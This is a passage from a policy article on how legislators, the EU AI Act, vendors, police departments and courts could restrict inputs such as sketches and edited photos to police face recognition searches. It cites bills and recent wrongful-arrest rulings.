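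*California Assembly Bill AB642* (2023), as amended in March 2023, proposed a more general rule. It would have required each agency to describe the "parameters of acceptable inputs", prohibit sketches and keep a record of every query. The description of acceptable inputs could have covered substituted and edited pictures without listing each kind. The bill would also have required software with at least 98% true positives in NIST tests, though a score on photographs would not measure how well the software handles sketches.

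The bill never reached a vote of the full Assembly. A committee held it in May 2023, and it died on January 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA AB642* (2023). A narrower bill on police face recognition failed in August 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 1814*. New York, where detectives made the most striking edits, is not among Jones's thirteen states. A bill there on AI and face recognition in criminal investigations went to a Senate committee in May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10574* (2026).

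### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to supply instructions for them, but it does not list forbidden inputs. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. The high-risk category includes many police uses of face recognition and software that evaluates job applicants.

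Organisations that use a high-risk system must follow these instructions. If they control the input data, they must also ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. If a vendor specified "unedited photographs only", a police force that searched with a sketch would therefore breach its duties. An employer who used English-only software to interview people in German would be in a similar position. These duties may not apply to a general chatbot, even if people ask it about moles, unless its maker intends it for medical use.

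The Act also sets minimum contents for the logs of systems that identify people remotely. The logs must include the input data for searches that led to a match. The minimum doesn't include input data for searches that found nothing, so a log could meet it with the edited picture but without the original that failed to match.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Under the Act, most of them were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

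### Vendors and police departments

Vendors could act sooner than legislators, and a refusal built into the software would reach every customer at once. So far, vendors have relied more on contract terms and disclaimers. According to Biometric Update, Clearview states that its results are inadmissible in court. Parabon's terms forbade face recognition searches on its predicted faces, but a California detective asked for one anyway. Parabon had to rely on customers to obey its rule because it did not control the search software, whereas the company that runs the search can enforce its own.

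Vendors may not want their systems to refuse sketches. Several have advertised sketch searches as a feature, and a vendor that refuses sketches could lose a sale to one that accepts them. A legal minimum standard would remove this disadvantage because every vendor would have to meet it.

Police departments can also restrict themselves. The Georgetown researchers recommended that departments stop using celebrity lookalikes, forbid pasted features, and set minimum standards for pixel density and how much of the face is visible. Police would discard a picture that failed these standards instead of "enhancing" it. Two analysts would have to choose the same candidate independently before the department treated it as a lead. The researchers also wanted police to hold a photo line-up and find a concrete link between the suspect and the crime, such as a shared address. The link is especially important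 because of the ACLU of Maryland's objection to line-ups.

These rules are sensible, but departments can ignore rules they write for themselves, as The Washington Post found when it compared arrests with departments' policies. For police searches, it seems best for legislators to forbid a short list of inputs, require vendors to block the ones software can recognise, and make officers document the source of every probe image. A chatbot developer needs less outside direction on how to handle missing photographs, because it controls the software and its customers want the problem fixed.

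### Courts

Courts usually consider these searches only after an arrest. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed with his lawsuit against a Florence police detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), police arrested Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law.

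The ruling concerns reliance on a match, not the kind of picture that produced it. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the probe image was a still from the bank's security camera. A ban on sketches and edited faces would therefore not have prevented the arrest. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether he is liable.

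Another federal judge, Judith Levy, had dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer in September 2025. Levy called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The arrest was based only partly on face recognition, so a rule against uncorroborated matches might not have helped Woodruff. Police who add weak evidence, such as a line-up built around a lookalike, may therefore still avoid liability.

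Meredith's reasoning about the warrant could matter more for invalid inputs. He found "good reason" to think the detective would not have got the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. In Florida, Dillon's lawyers make a similar argument about the quality of the probe image. If courts accept this reasoning, an officer who searches with a sketch or a pasted face would have to tell the judge when applying for a warrant, even in a state with no law on the subject.
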